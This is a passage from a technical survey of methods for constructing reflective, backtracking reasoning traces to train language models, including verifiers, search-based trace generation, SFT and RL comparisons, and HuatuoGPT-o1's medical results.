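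Mang and colleagues suspect that many miracle steps come from memory. When they had the model answer without reasoning, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other kinds of flawed solutions. The same could happen with medical exam questions that have been public for years.

Larger models make these errors too. Mang and colleagues selected 32 questions where the small model's correct answers all rested on flawed reasoning. On these questions, 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers and 12 of o4-mini's 25 also rested on flawed reasoning. Because the questions were chosen this way, these rates are not typical.

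In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected maths solutions with correct final answers from three models and used Qwen3-32B to look for invalid steps. It found them in 20 to 40% of the solutions. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with RL. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers reached through flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

These rates depend on the judge. Several other models that Ding and colleagues tested as judges were too critical, objecting to things like unsimplified fractions. But when they penalised the solutions that Qwen3-32B had flagged, the trained model did better on AIME 2024 than with answer-only rewards, so the flags seem to have identified real weaknesses.

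*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) tests for guessing by removing the last 10% of the thinking in a correct trace and having the model finish it again, which requires no judge of the reasoning. The new ending was more likely to be wrong when the correct trace was short, which suggests that the original answer was partly luck.

Training on such traces can make a model worse. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on growing numbers of its own correct solutions to a fixed set of problems. Performance levelled off, and on GSM8K it eventually declined. They suspected that the model was learning irrelevant or incorrect steps that happened to appear in correct solutions.

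In one experiment, researchers looked for steps from which a model usually went on to a wrong answer, and inserted them into correct solutions. Every solution still ended correctly, so an answer checker would have accepted them all. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the model that had generated them.

Their remedy scores individual steps. For a problem $x$ and steps $y_1, \dots, y_i$, the model finishes the solution several times, and $Q(x, y_{1:i})$ is the expected success rate. The value of step $i$ is the change it makes:

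$$A_i = Q(x, y_{1:i}) - Q(x, y_{1:i-1})$$

A step that lowers the model's success rate is suspect even in a solution that recovers from it. In their main experiments, Setlur and colleagues identified the first step in a failed solution after which the model usually failed, and trained the model to prefer a correct solution over the part of the failed one up to that step. This improved performance as much as using eight times as many synthetic problems.

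Reflective traces contain wrong steps by design but retract them, whereas Setlur and colleagues mixed wrong steps into otherwise direct solutions. The result therefore doesn't count directly against reflective traces, but it does mean that their retractions have to be accurate. An answer checker won't detect whether a trace abandons a sound step or keeps a faulty one.

### Checking each step with a logic solver

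*LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks the steps while the model is still writing. The model must divide each step into the premises it uses, any background assumption (such as "a father is a parent"), and a conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates the step into formal logic. Z3, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, then tests the premises and assumptions together with the negation of the conclusion. If they cannot all be true, the conclusion follows from the premises and assumptions.

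Each step gets a score that combines this result with a check that its premises come from the problem and its assumptions are acceptable. If the score is below 0.8, the model receives a short description of the failure and rewrites the step. The description is much more specific than the bare False in Chen and colleagues' search, and the model receives it before later steps can build on the mistake. After two failed rewrites, the program keeps the highest-scoring version and continues, so an unverified step can remain.

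Hu and colleagues tested the method on eight reasoning benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, and the share of problems it answered correctly with every step verified rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy hardly changed (55.1% to 56.8%), but that share rose from 9.2% to 32.8%.

They also turned the search into about 6,000 training traces. Many of these contain a rejected step, then a special token that marks a backtrack, then the verified replacement. Hu and colleagues used only problems with a correct final answer and a fully verified path. The fine-tuned models work without the solver:

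| Model | Accuracy before SFT | Accuracy after SFT | Unverified steps before SFT | Unverified steps after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 68.1% | 41.7% | 43.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.6% | 63.1% | 37.9% | 46.3% |

Accuracy rose considerably, but so did the share of steps the solver could not verify. Training on verified reasoning evidently did not teach these two models to write more of it. The backtracks may still have helped, since a Qwen model trained on traces with backtracks had fewer unverified steps than one trained without them.

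A valid step may be left unverified because GPT-4o-mini translated it badly or Z3 was unable to decide. A verified step can also be wrong, since it may rely on a doubtful assumption and the model that checks the assumptions is instructed to be lenient.

The method also suits only some subjects, and works best when the answer follows strictly from the stated premises. The most likely cause of a patient's heart failure does not follow strictly from the symptoms. A solver could verify such a step only if someone added the medical knowledge as an assumption, and judging that assumption would then be the hard part.

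### Judging answers without a reference

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, do without reference answers altogether. In their main maths experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote eight solutions to each of about 53,000 questions and then judged them itself in three stages:

1. It guesses the question from the solution alone and compares the guess with the real question.
2. It looks for factual, arithmetical and logical errors.
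3. It decides whether the solution is complete and correct.

The model repeats each stage five times, and a single negative verdict is enough to reject the solution. The first stage takes two calls, so full checking of eight solutions takes $8 \times 4 \times 5 = 160$ calls. Lee and Liang then fine-tuned the model on the accepted solutions:

| Training data | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 (a university-run maths contest) |
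|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.3% | 39.3% |
| Unfiltered solutions | 62.3% | 41.0% |
| Accepted by a single correctness prompt, five votes | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Accepted by all three stages, five votes | 69.3% | 46.0% |

The full procedure produces an average gain of 8.4 points. (The 16.7 points in the abstract are the sum of the two gains.) Filtering mattered even more in programming, because training on unfiltered solutions made the model worse than it was at the start.

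Stricter judging did not always help. With one solution per question, AIME accuracy was 63.7% with three votes but 60.3% with five, probably because too few solutions survived. With eight solutions, accuracy was 61.0% with either one or three votes and 69.3% with five. That 8.3-point jump is large enough to suggest that some of the gain is noise, though the scores on HMMT rose more evenly.

Repeated judging mainly removes errors that vary from one call to the next. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 40% of the answers are right. The judge always accepts 90% of the right answers and never accepts the other 10%. For 60% of the wrong answers, the judge accepts each one on three calls out of four. It accepts each of the remaining wrong answers on one call in 20. After one call, 56% of the accepted answers are right. With a majority vote over very many calls, the figure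 falls to 50%, because the wrong answers that the judge usually accepts now pass every time.

Lee and Liang's unanimity rule avoids this problem. In the same example, five unanimous votes would raise the figure to about 81%. But more votes don't help if the model always accepts a particular wrong answer, and a model that judges its own work is likely to have such blind spots. Using different models as judges may help less than expected. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading models made such similar errors that their votes were worth only about two independent ones. Lee and Liang warn that their method can reinforce systematic mistakes.

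### Which problems drop out

Even a verifier that made no mistakes would leave out the problems that the generator never solves. The table below assumes 12 independent answers per problem. The last column also assumes that the verifier accepts all right answers and 3.5% of wrong ones.

| Chance that an answer is right | Problems solved within 12 answers | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
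| 30% | 99% | 92% |
| 5% | 46% | 60% |
| 1% | 11% | 22% |

The data therefore over-represents problems that the generator can already solve, and its examples of the hardest problems are the least reliable. Other errors worsen both effects. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, one judge without reference answers rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Ding and colleagues found that flawed reasoning behind right answers is also most common on problems that the model rarely solves.

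HuatuoGPT-o1 lost only 4% of its problems, and saving just one trace per problem further limited the bias toward problems that GPT-4o solves more often. If Chen and colleagues had kept every accepted trace, a problem that GPT-4o solves 90% of the time would have contributed about nine times as many traces as one it solves 10% of the time.

This bias can get worse if the fine-tuned model generates the next round of data. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical analysis of AI systems that learn from their own discoveries, shows that if the verifier's false-acceptance rate stays fixed, invalid results can accumulate faster than new valid ones. To prevent this, the verifier has to get stricter as the problems get harder.

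A verifier might discard solutions that are useful for training. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), a model trained on 50 solutions with wrong final answers reasoned roughly as well as one trained on 50 correct solutions.

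## What other ways are there to make such traces?

In the HuatuoGPT-o1 search, GPT-4o makes the mistakes, the verifier detects them, and GPT-4o then writes the *turn*, the passage where the trace changes course. In other methods, the mistakes can come from a search program or from the model being trained, and the turn can be as short as a single token. These choices affect whether a model trains on mistakes it would make itself, and whether the text before a turn gives any reason to change course.

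### Writing out a search

The simplest method needs no language model to write the traces. In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines a few given numbers with the four arithmetic operations to reach a target. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, wrote programs that solve these puzzles by trial and error, and recorded what the programs tried as text. (Gandhi also led the later Countdown experiments with Llama and Qwen.)

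Four numbers form six pairs, and each pair can be combined with any of four operations, so there are 24 possible first moves. The remaining three numbers allow 12 moves and the last two allow four, which makes $24 \times 12 \times 4 = 1{,}152$ possible sequences.

In one example, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. A direct solution takes three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80 and 98 − 80 = 18. In the search trace, the program tries five first moves, then five more from each of the resulting positions. It then returns to a position it generated early on and finds a different solution, which ends with 30 − 12 = 18. The trace contains 31 operations, 28 of which aren't part of the solution. It records each return only as a line such as "Moving to Node #0,4". The programs use rules of thumb to choose where to go next, such as how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target,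 but the traces don't include these rules.

Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 traces with 12 search strategies and kept all of them, including the 43% that never reached the target. They then trained two 250-million-parameter models from scratch, one on the traces and one on direct solutions to the same puzzles. On new sets of numbers, the model trained on traces solved 51.3% of puzzles and the other solved 25.7%, even though the traces included only 285,000 correct solutions and the other model's training data had 500,000.

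The search model has one advantage in this comparison. It can try dozens of moves, and Gandhi and colleagues count a puzzle as solved if a correct solution appears anywhere in the trace, while the other model gets a single try. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to search in text, but not that searching beats several direct attempts of the same total length.

The model could also improve on the programs that generated its training traces. Three rounds of the STaR cycle raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and a form of RL raised it by about 6. The improved models solved roughly 36% of 10,000 training puzzles that the original search had failed to solve, and about 4% of 10,000 puzzles that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

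### Adding correct steps to a failed search

The search programs waste many moves, and a model trained on their traces learns to do the same. In *Guided Stream of Search*, Moon, Park and Song (2024) used known solutions to make the traces more efficient. They first gave the model hints, as in STaR, putting the opening steps of the solution at the start of the trace and having the model continue. Given one correct step, the model solved 73% of puzzles, and given two, it solved 92%.

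However, the model would rarely have written these traces unaided. Their average loss under the model was 0.11 with one step, 0.23 with two and 0.35 with the full solution. Training on such improbable text can change a model's parameters a lot, and Moon and colleagues worried that this would damage the model's existing search ability.

Their solution was to keep the model's own failures as a lead-in to each correct step:

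1. The model searches without help.
2. If it fails, a program finds the last correct position in the trace and picks one of the moves that the model tried from there.
3. The program replaces that move with the correct one and deletes everything after it.
4. The model continues the search from the new position.

The program repeats this for each step of the solution until the trace succeeds. For example, suppose the numbers are 84, 2, 14 and 15, and the target is 26. The model first divides 84 by 14, which does not lead to a solution, and later subtracts 14 from 15. The program replaces the subtraction with 14 + 15 = 29, the first step of the known solution 84 − 2 × (14 + 15). The finished trace reads as if the model had abandoned the division and found the addition itself, but the program took the addition from the known solution.

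In a later version, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2025), Moon and colleagues call the method Guided-ReST. They compare it with ReST, the plain cycle of generating, filtering and fine-tuning. The figures below are for Llama-3.2-1B on Countdown, and a puzzle counts as solved if any of the tries succeeds:

| Training | One try | 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
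| Stream of Search only | 55.3% | 77.1% |
| Followed by ReST | 62.3% | 76.6% |
| Followed by Guided-ReST | 62.7% | 96.8% |

The guidance made almost no difference with one try. With 32 tries, it added 20 points, while ReST added nothing. This is to be expected, because filtering alone provides no examples from puzzles the model cannot solve, and the correct steps supply them. RL further improved the Guided-ReST model but did not help the ReST model.

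The method also helped with repairing faulty programs, but the effect was much smaller. In Moon and colleagues' tests on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 33.9% of the problems within 32 tries with the method, compared with 30.4% with ReST.

### From a search tree to prose

A program can list every legal move in Countdown, but not every possible next step in a mathematical proof or calculation, so *ASTRO* (Kim, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to propose the steps. The team, based mainly at Meta, wanted to turn Llama 3 into a reasoning model. Many earlier attempts to reproduce o1 or R1 had started from models that already showed some reflective behaviour, so it was unclear whether the same methods would work on a model without it.

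Their data came from Monte Carlo tree search, in which each node is a partial solution and each branch adds a step. At each node, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct proposes eight possible next steps. It then completes the solution 16 times from each one, and a verifier compares the answers with the reference. If 12 of the 16 are correct, the step scores 0.75.

The search program next has to decide where to continue. It starts at the top of the tree and, at each node $S$, follows the step $a$ with the highest value of

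$$Q(S, a) + \pi(a \mid S)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(S)}}{1 + N(S, a)}$$

Here $Q(S, a)$ is the average score of everything the search has found so far through step $a$, $\pi(a \mid S)$ is the probability the model assigns to that step, and $N$ counts visits. The second term favours steps the search has rarely tried. For example, at a node with 16 visits, a step with probability 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.8 if the search has never tried it and 0.2 if it has tried it three times.

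The program runs 32 rounds for each problem. If every round expands a node, the program generates $32 \times 8 \times 16 = 4{,}096$ completed solutions per problem, or about 85 million for the 20,700 trees that Kim and colleagues built. HuatuoGPT-o1's search needs at most 12 answers per problem.

To turn a tree into a trace, the program picks one ending with the correct answer and up to two endings with wrong answers. It writes out the steps to a wrong ending, returns to the last step that this path shares with the next one, and continues along the next path. In one example, the trace reaches a wrong answer at node 68, goes back to node 16 and reaches the correct answer at node 96. If the two paths share only the problem, the trace starts again from the beginning.

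Two rules control the quality of the traces. The wrong answers in a trace must all be different, which prevents the kind of repetition seen with the cardiac patient. The correct ending must also be soundly reasoned. The Llama model checks its reasoning eight times for skipped calculations, missing cases and lucky guesses, and it must pass every time.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then rewrites the steps as continuous prose. Wherever the trace backtracks, the program inserts a fixed question, "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far?", and a statement of uncertainty. The model adds a sentence about which step to return to.

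The program also inserts the question after promising steps and after the final answer, but there it adds a statement that the solution seems correct. Because either verdict can follow the question, a model trained on these traces has to learn to evaluate the solution after generating the question.

The program, not Llama, inserts the expressions of doubt. It does so because the branch ended in a wrong answer, and its template doesn't explain the error. A model trained on ASTRO's traces therefore has to learn without explanations what distinguishes a solution it should abandon from one it should keep. By contrast, GPT-4o in the HuatuoGPT-o1 search at least has to write an objection to its rejected answer.

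### What ASTRO's backtracks added

About 14,000 of the trees contained a correct ending that passed the check, and they yielded 105,000 traces. Kim and colleagues selected 36,100 of these, aiming for one direct solution and three traces with backtracking for each problem. These contain about 18,700 returns to an intermediate step and 8,200 complete restarts. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the selected traces for one pass and included the wrong branches in the loss.

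For RL, they chose about 8,700 moderately difficult problems, which the fine-tuned model solved in at least 1% but less than 75% of 64 attempts. The update was similar to the one in *DeepSeek-R1*, except that they subtracted the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

ASTRO's traces differ from ordinary training data in two ways, since they contain backtracks and their correct solutions come from an expensive search. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the same number of direct solutions from the same trees and then gave it the same RL training:

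| Model | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 65.8% | 37.5% | 10.0% |
| Direct solutions, SFT | 65.8% | 45.2% | 16.7% |
| ASTRO, SFT | 69.6% | 51.9% | 13.3% or 16.3% |
| Direct solutions, SFT and RL | 79.8% | 60.5% | 27.1% |
| ASTRO, SFT and RL | 81.8% | 64.4% | 30.0% |

(AMC is an easier competition that students take before AIME. Two tables in the paper give different AIME scores for the ASTRO model after SFT.)

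The model trained on traces with backtracks scored only 2 to 4 points higher on each of the three tests than the direct model, whose SFT data had no backtracks. The direct model gained 14 to 23 points over the original Llama, which was about 86% of ASTRO's total gain when averaged over the three tests. Most of the improvement therefore came from RL and from the quality of the solutions.

Differences this small are also uncertain. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 2.9 points is less than one problem, although Kim and colleagues averaged the AIME and AMC scores over 16 runs. The ASTRO model stayed ahead on the average of the three tests throughout RL, which is some evidence that the effect is real.

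They also report that the model backtracked more as RL progressed, and that the number of backtracks correlated with accuracy at 0.82 to 0.85 across the saved versions of the model. This is weak evidence that the backtracks caused the improvement, because anything else that rose steadily during training would show a similar correlation. The average response, for example, grew from under 2,000 tokens to about 6,000 over the same run.

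The method did not work on every Llama model. When Kim and colleagues tried it on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the responses became longer and longer until accuracy collapsed.

### Training on the reaction but not the mistake

Like HuatuoGPT-o1, Stream of Search and ASTRO include the mistakes in the loss. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Step Back to Leap Forward*, avoid this with a method called Self-Backtracking. Each of their backtracking examples contains the beginning of a correct Countdown solution, one wrong step and a special token that means "go back". The example ends there. For a puzzle $x$, the loss is

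$$-\log \pi_\theta(\text{prefix} \mid x) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(\text{go back} \mid x, \text{prefix}, \text{wrong step})$$

The wrong step appears only to the right of the bar, so the model learns to respond to it but not to write it. Yang and colleagues mixed these examples with an equal number of ordinary solutions, which show how to continue correctly.

A program supplies the mistakes. Two fifths are false equations, two fifths use numbers that aren't available, and one fifth are legal moves that depart from the reference solution. Only the last kind requires looking ahead, and some of those moves may not be mistakes, because a Countdown puzzle can have more than one solution, as the example with a target of 18 does.

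At test time, the model only signals that a step is bad. An outside program does the rest:

1. It samples $N$ continuations from the model.
2. It takes some of those that contain the token, removes their last step and has the model continue from there.
3. It returns the candidate to which the model assigns the highest average probability per token.

The removed step is no longer in the model's input, so the model can write it again. Yang and colleagues found that second attempts after backtracking were much less varied, and that further rounds of backtracking helped little.

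| Training and test method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct solutions, one answer | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Backtracking data, one answer | 28.9% | 27.6% |
| Backtracking data, 32 samples, no returns | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| Backtracking data, 32 samples, one round of returns | 73.5% | 64.1% |

When the models gave a single answer, the backtracking data did not help the smaller model and made the larger one worse. Nearly all the improvement came from sampling 32 continuations and discarding those that contained the token. Backtracking itself added only 3 to 4 points. The token was therefore useful mainly as a built-in verifier.

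Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller model on correct solutions found this way, and one round raised its single-answer accuracy by about 40 points. They used backtracking to find better direct solutions, and the final model no longer needed the search. The published version (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a maze task, on which the method also improved performance and efficiency.

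### Learning where to return

Artificial mistakes may not resemble the ones a model makes. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) collect real mistakes with a framework they call Pyligent. They fine-tune a model on correct solutions, then have it continue from various points in those solutions. A rule-based checker tests each new step and returns a reason when a continuation fails, as the logic solver does in LogicTrack.

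Suppose the model leaves the correct path after step 1 and breaks a rule at step 4. The training input then contains all four steps, and the target is an instruction to go back to step 1, together with the checker's reason. As in Self-Backtracking, the failed steps are not part of the target. But the model sees the whole failed branch and has to name the step to return to, which may be several steps back.

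When the trained model writes such an instruction at test time, a program deletes steps 2 to 4. In the main Sudoku experiments, the program replaces them with a short note containing the reason, the first step of the abandoned branch and the step that failed. The model is trained to continue after these notes but never to write them. On 4×4 Sudoku, versions with notes solved more puzzles than versions without, presumably because they were less likely to repeat the same mistake.

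| Task | Trained on correct solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | 3.8% | 76.5% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | 65% | 82% |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles | 48% | 66% |
| Blocksworld | 29.4% | 50.4% |

In the hidden graph task, the model has to find a path through a network to a goal, but it sees only the links out of its current position. It cannot know in advance which links lead to a dead end, so even a perfect reasoner would sometimes have to turn back. The huge gain on this task is close to a best case for this kind of training.

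Blocksworld, a planning task about rearranging stacks of blocks, is closer to an ordinary problem because the model has all the information from the start. On about a quarter of the test tasks, Pyligent succeeded and the comparison model failed, but only about 11% of those successes involved a backtrack. Pyligent also trains on the correct steps that the model finds while exploring, which probably explains many of the other successes.

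Beresnev and colleagues alternate between exploring and training, so the mistakes in each round come from the current model. When they instead trained a fresh copy on all of the collected data at once, it solved 69% of the mixed Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82% for the alternating method. This fits the idea that a model learns more from its own current mistakes, but the two training schedules also differed in other ways. Training with three passes over the failed branches instead of one made the model better at choosing where to return, but it usually solved fewer puzzles.

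### Joining whole attempts and checks

Sudoku and Blocksworld have rules that a program can apply to every step. In mathematics it is usually easier to check the final answer, so Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R*, build their traces from complete attempts. They sample five solutions to each problem from the model they intend to train. They then join up to three wrong solutions and one correct solution, with a written check after each:

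$$s_1, v_1, s_2, v_2, \dots, s_k, v_k$$

Here $s_j$ is an attempt and $v_j$ is the check that follows it. Problems the model often gets wrong receive longer traces, so the model learns to put more effort into harder problems. The loss covers all the checks and the final, correct attempt, but not the wrong attempts.

Language models write the checks. When Ma and colleagues simply asked for a check, the models tended to solve the problem again and compare the results, which can easily repeat the original mistake. The researchers therefore asked for checks that verify the answer without re-solving the problem. For "27 increased by twice a number is 39", such a check substitutes the proposed answer, 6, and confirms that 27 + 2 × 6 = 39.

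They compared this training with two alternatives, the worked solutions that come with the problems and long traces copied from QwQ-32B-Preview, a larger reasoning model. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 35.3% | 35.6% |
| Original worked solutions | 22.7% | 30.8% | 42.1% |
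| Traces copied from QwQ | 39.5% | 42.0% | 58.4% |
| S2R, SFT | 36.7% | 42.4% | 59.3% |
| S2R, SFT and RL | 40.3% | 44.1% | 62.4% |

Training on S2R's traces helped far more than training on the original worked solutions, which made two of the three models worse. But the correct attempts in S2R's traces were also in the model's own wording, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the checks and how much from the familiar wording.

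SFT got the models to check their answers habitually, but they weren't very good at it. After SFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B corrected 6.5% of its wrong first answers and changed 2.0% of its right ones to wrong. RL that rewarded only the final answer raised the first figure to 13.6% and lowered the second to 1.0%.

Joining attempts also makes the text discontinuous, because the model wrote the correct attempt without seeing the wrong ones. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that traces that stitch arbitrary wrong attempts to a correct one are harder for models to fit than traces that return to a promising earlier step.

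This is probably because a trace that returns to a shared step builds on something already in the text, while a stitched trace starts over. The losses that Moon and colleagues measured for hinted traces illustrate the same general problem, that correct text can be a poor fit for the model that has to learn it. ASTRO avoids the break in most cases by returning to a shared step. S2R reduces the difficulty by leaving wrong attempts out of its loss and by using checks that refer directly to the attempt before them.

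### Restarting from partial attempts

*Satori* (Shen, Zeng et al., 2025) uses three models to write the traces. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct generates several solutions, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct criticises them and suggests improvements, and a reward model selects the best result. Special tokens at the start of a step show whether the step continues the current reasoning, reflects on it or explores another solution.

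Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only 10,000 of these traces. It adopted the format but used it badly. On MATH-500, when the fine-tuned model changed a finished answer after reflecting, 79.4% of the changes were from right to wrong. (The figure leaves out answers that stayed the same or went from one wrong answer to another.)

They then relied on RL to teach the model when to reconsider. Besides complete problems, the RL stage uses partial solutions that the model wrote earlier, some from correct attempts and some from wrong ones. A program cuts off the last few steps, adds the token for reflection and has the model continue. The reward includes the usual score for the final answer, a score from a reward model and a bonus

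$$b = \begin{cases} +\beta & \text{if a wrong attempt becomes right} \\ -\beta & \text{if a right attempt becomes wrong} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. This gives the model many opportunities to repair its own mistakes, and it also penalises changing an answer that was right. After RL, the share of harmful changes on MATH-500 fell from 79.4% to 39.0%.

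Shen and colleagues also trained a version without the reflecting and exploring steps, using the same amount of SFT and RL data. It did almost as well as the full version on GSM8K (93.1% against 93.2%) and MATH-500 (84.4% against 85.6%), but worse on the harder competitions, AMC 2023 (60.0% against 67.5%) and AIME 2024 (10.0% against 20.0%). The AIME difference is three problems out of 30, so it is much less certain than it looks.

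### Copying a model that already reflects

Once a model has learned through RL to reflect, other developers can train their own models on its traces instead of constructing traces themselves. This is called distillation. DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on traces from R1, without any RL on the smaller models. A developer can also ask a capable model such as Claude to write traces that include backtracking.

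In a distilled trace, the teacher makes a mistake, notices it and changes course without being told whether its answer is correct, although a verifier may later discard the trace. The teacher therefore chooses when to check with only the question to go on, as the student will have to do on new questions. In the HuatuoGPT-o1 and ASTRO traces, the changes of course depend on information that the trained model won't have.

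However, the mistakes in distilled traces are the teacher's. A small model may make different ones and may not be able to follow the teacher's corrections. Distillation also requires a model that already reflects, so it can't be used to produce the first one. Kim and colleagues give this as a reason for building ASTRO's traces from a search.

Ma and colleagues compared S2R's constructed traces with traces copied from QwQ, using equally small sets of about 3,000 to 4,600 traces per model. After SFT, the copied traces gave scores nearly 3 points higher on Llama and less than 1 point lower on the two Qwen models. Constructed traces can evidently compete with copied ones at that scale, at least before RL. The experiment does not cover the much larger sets of distilled traces that developers such as DeepSeek-AI use.

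### The methods side by side

The last column shows whether SFT also trains the model to write the mistakes.

| Method | Source of the mistake | What detects it | What writes the turn | Mistake in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1 | GPT-4o | Verifier with a reference answer | GPT-4o | Yes |
| Stream of Search | Search program | Search program | Search program | Yes |
| Guided-ReST | Model being trained | Known solution | Program that inserts the correct step | Yes |
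| ASTRO | Llama-3.3-70B | Verifier with a reference answer | Fixed phrases and Llama-3.3-70B | Yes |
| Self-Backtracking | Program | Program | Program (a single token) | No |
| Search, Fail, Recover | Model being trained | Rule-based checker | Program, using the checker's reason | No |
| S2R | Model being trained | Reference answer | Language model that writes the check | No |
| Satori | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct | Llama-3.1-70B as critic | Generator and critic together | Yes |
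| Distillation | Teacher model | Teacher model | Teacher model | Yes |

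## How much do models gain, and what does reinforcement learning add?

The 8B version of HuatuoGPT-o1 scores about 8 percentage points higher on medical tests than the Llama model it started from. Fine-tuning on GPT-4o's final responses alone gives 2.7 of those points, adding the reflective traces gives another 1.8, and reinforcement learning (RL) gives the remaining 3.6. RL adds less when the model has not first trained on reflective traces.

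### What the reflective traces added

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct on different versions of their data, then trained three of the copies further with RL. They tested the models on MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA (questions about the findings of research papers) and the medical parts of MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two collections of harder questions. The scores are percentages, and the last column is their unweighted average.

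| Training | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 56.0 | 75.2 | 58.2 | 44.1 | 58.4 |
| Exam questions with the correct option | 60.0 | 55.5 | 74.1 | 54.3 | 46.9 | 58.2 |
| Final responses without reasoning | 65.2 | 58.1 | 75.4 | 58.5 | 48.7 | 61.2 |
| Simple reasoning | 66.6 | 59.2 | 75.4 | 57.0 | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Reflective traces | 69.0 | 57.9 | 77.7 | 59.4 | 51.0 | 63.0 |
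| Final responses, then RL | 66.4 | 58.6 | 76.3 | 60.1 | 49.8 | 62.2 |
| Simple reasoning, then RL | 68.7 | 58.4 | 77.5 | 60.2 | 53.1 | 63.6 |
| Reflective traces, then RL | 72.6 | 60.4 | 79.2 | 63.1 | 57.5 | 66.6 |

Training on the correct option alone did not help on average. Training on GPT-4o's final responses did, probably because they explain the answer and so contain medical information that an option's name lacks. Simple reasoning was no better than the responses alone, and reflective traces were about 2 points better than either.

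The advantage did not extend to MedMCQA, where the model trained on reflective traces scored 57.9% and the one trained on simple reasoning scored 59.2%. The 70B version of HuatuoGPT-o1 also scored lower on this test after SFT (70.1%) than before it (72.5%). RL more than made up the loss in both sizes.

It is hard to say how much of the 2 points comes from reflection itself, because Chen and colleagues did not include a control with linear explanations of the same length. The model trained on reflective traces wrote 712 tokens per question on average, compared with 281 for the one trained on simple reasoning. Longer traces give the model more computation before it answers and more medical text by GPT-4o to learn from.

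The simple traces are an imperfect comparison for another reason. They appear to be GPT-4o's first attempts, because Chen and colleagues label them with the same symbols, $e_0$ and $y_0$. In the full data set, the first answer was wrong in 38% of cases. Unless Chen and colleagues removed those cases, many of the simple traces contain a wrong diagnosis, which would exaggerate the benefit of reflection. However, the prompt for the first attempt already includes an instruction to check, so the simple traces may contain some reflection, which would hide some of the benefit.

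GPT-4o was also much stronger than the 8B Llama, so part of the gain from SFT is ordinary learning from a better teacher. In Chen and colleagues' main results, SFT on reflective traces raised the 8B model's average across seven groups of medical questions from 55.4% to 59.8%, but the 70B model's only from 70.3% to 71.0%. This is consistent with the larger model having less to learn from GPT-4o, though it also had less room to improve.

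### The RL stage

For the second stage, Chen and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an RL algorithm, on the half of their problems held out from SFT. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from the text so far. A token's advantage $A$ is roughly the amount by which the result exceeded that prediction. In *DeepSeek-R1*, by contrast, the weight of an output depends on how it compares with other outputs for the same question.

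PPO also limits how far each update can go. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the response. With Chen and colleagues' setting, training maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\right)$$

where "clip" cuts off any ratio below 0.8 or above 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and turned out to be a good choice. Raising its probability to 0.12 increases the objective, but raising it further does not, until the model writes a new batch of responses.

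The reward depends almost entirely on the final answer:

$$r' = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verifier accepts the answer} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the verifier rejects the answer} \\ 0 & \text{if the response skips the reasoning} \end{cases}$$

The 0.1 reward makes a wrong answer with reasoning score slightly higher than an answer without reasoning, so the model has no incentive to drop the format on hard problems. Length and reflection earn no extra reward, so training makes checks and changes of approach more likely only if they tend to appear in responses that end correctly.

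The full reward includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$r = r' - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

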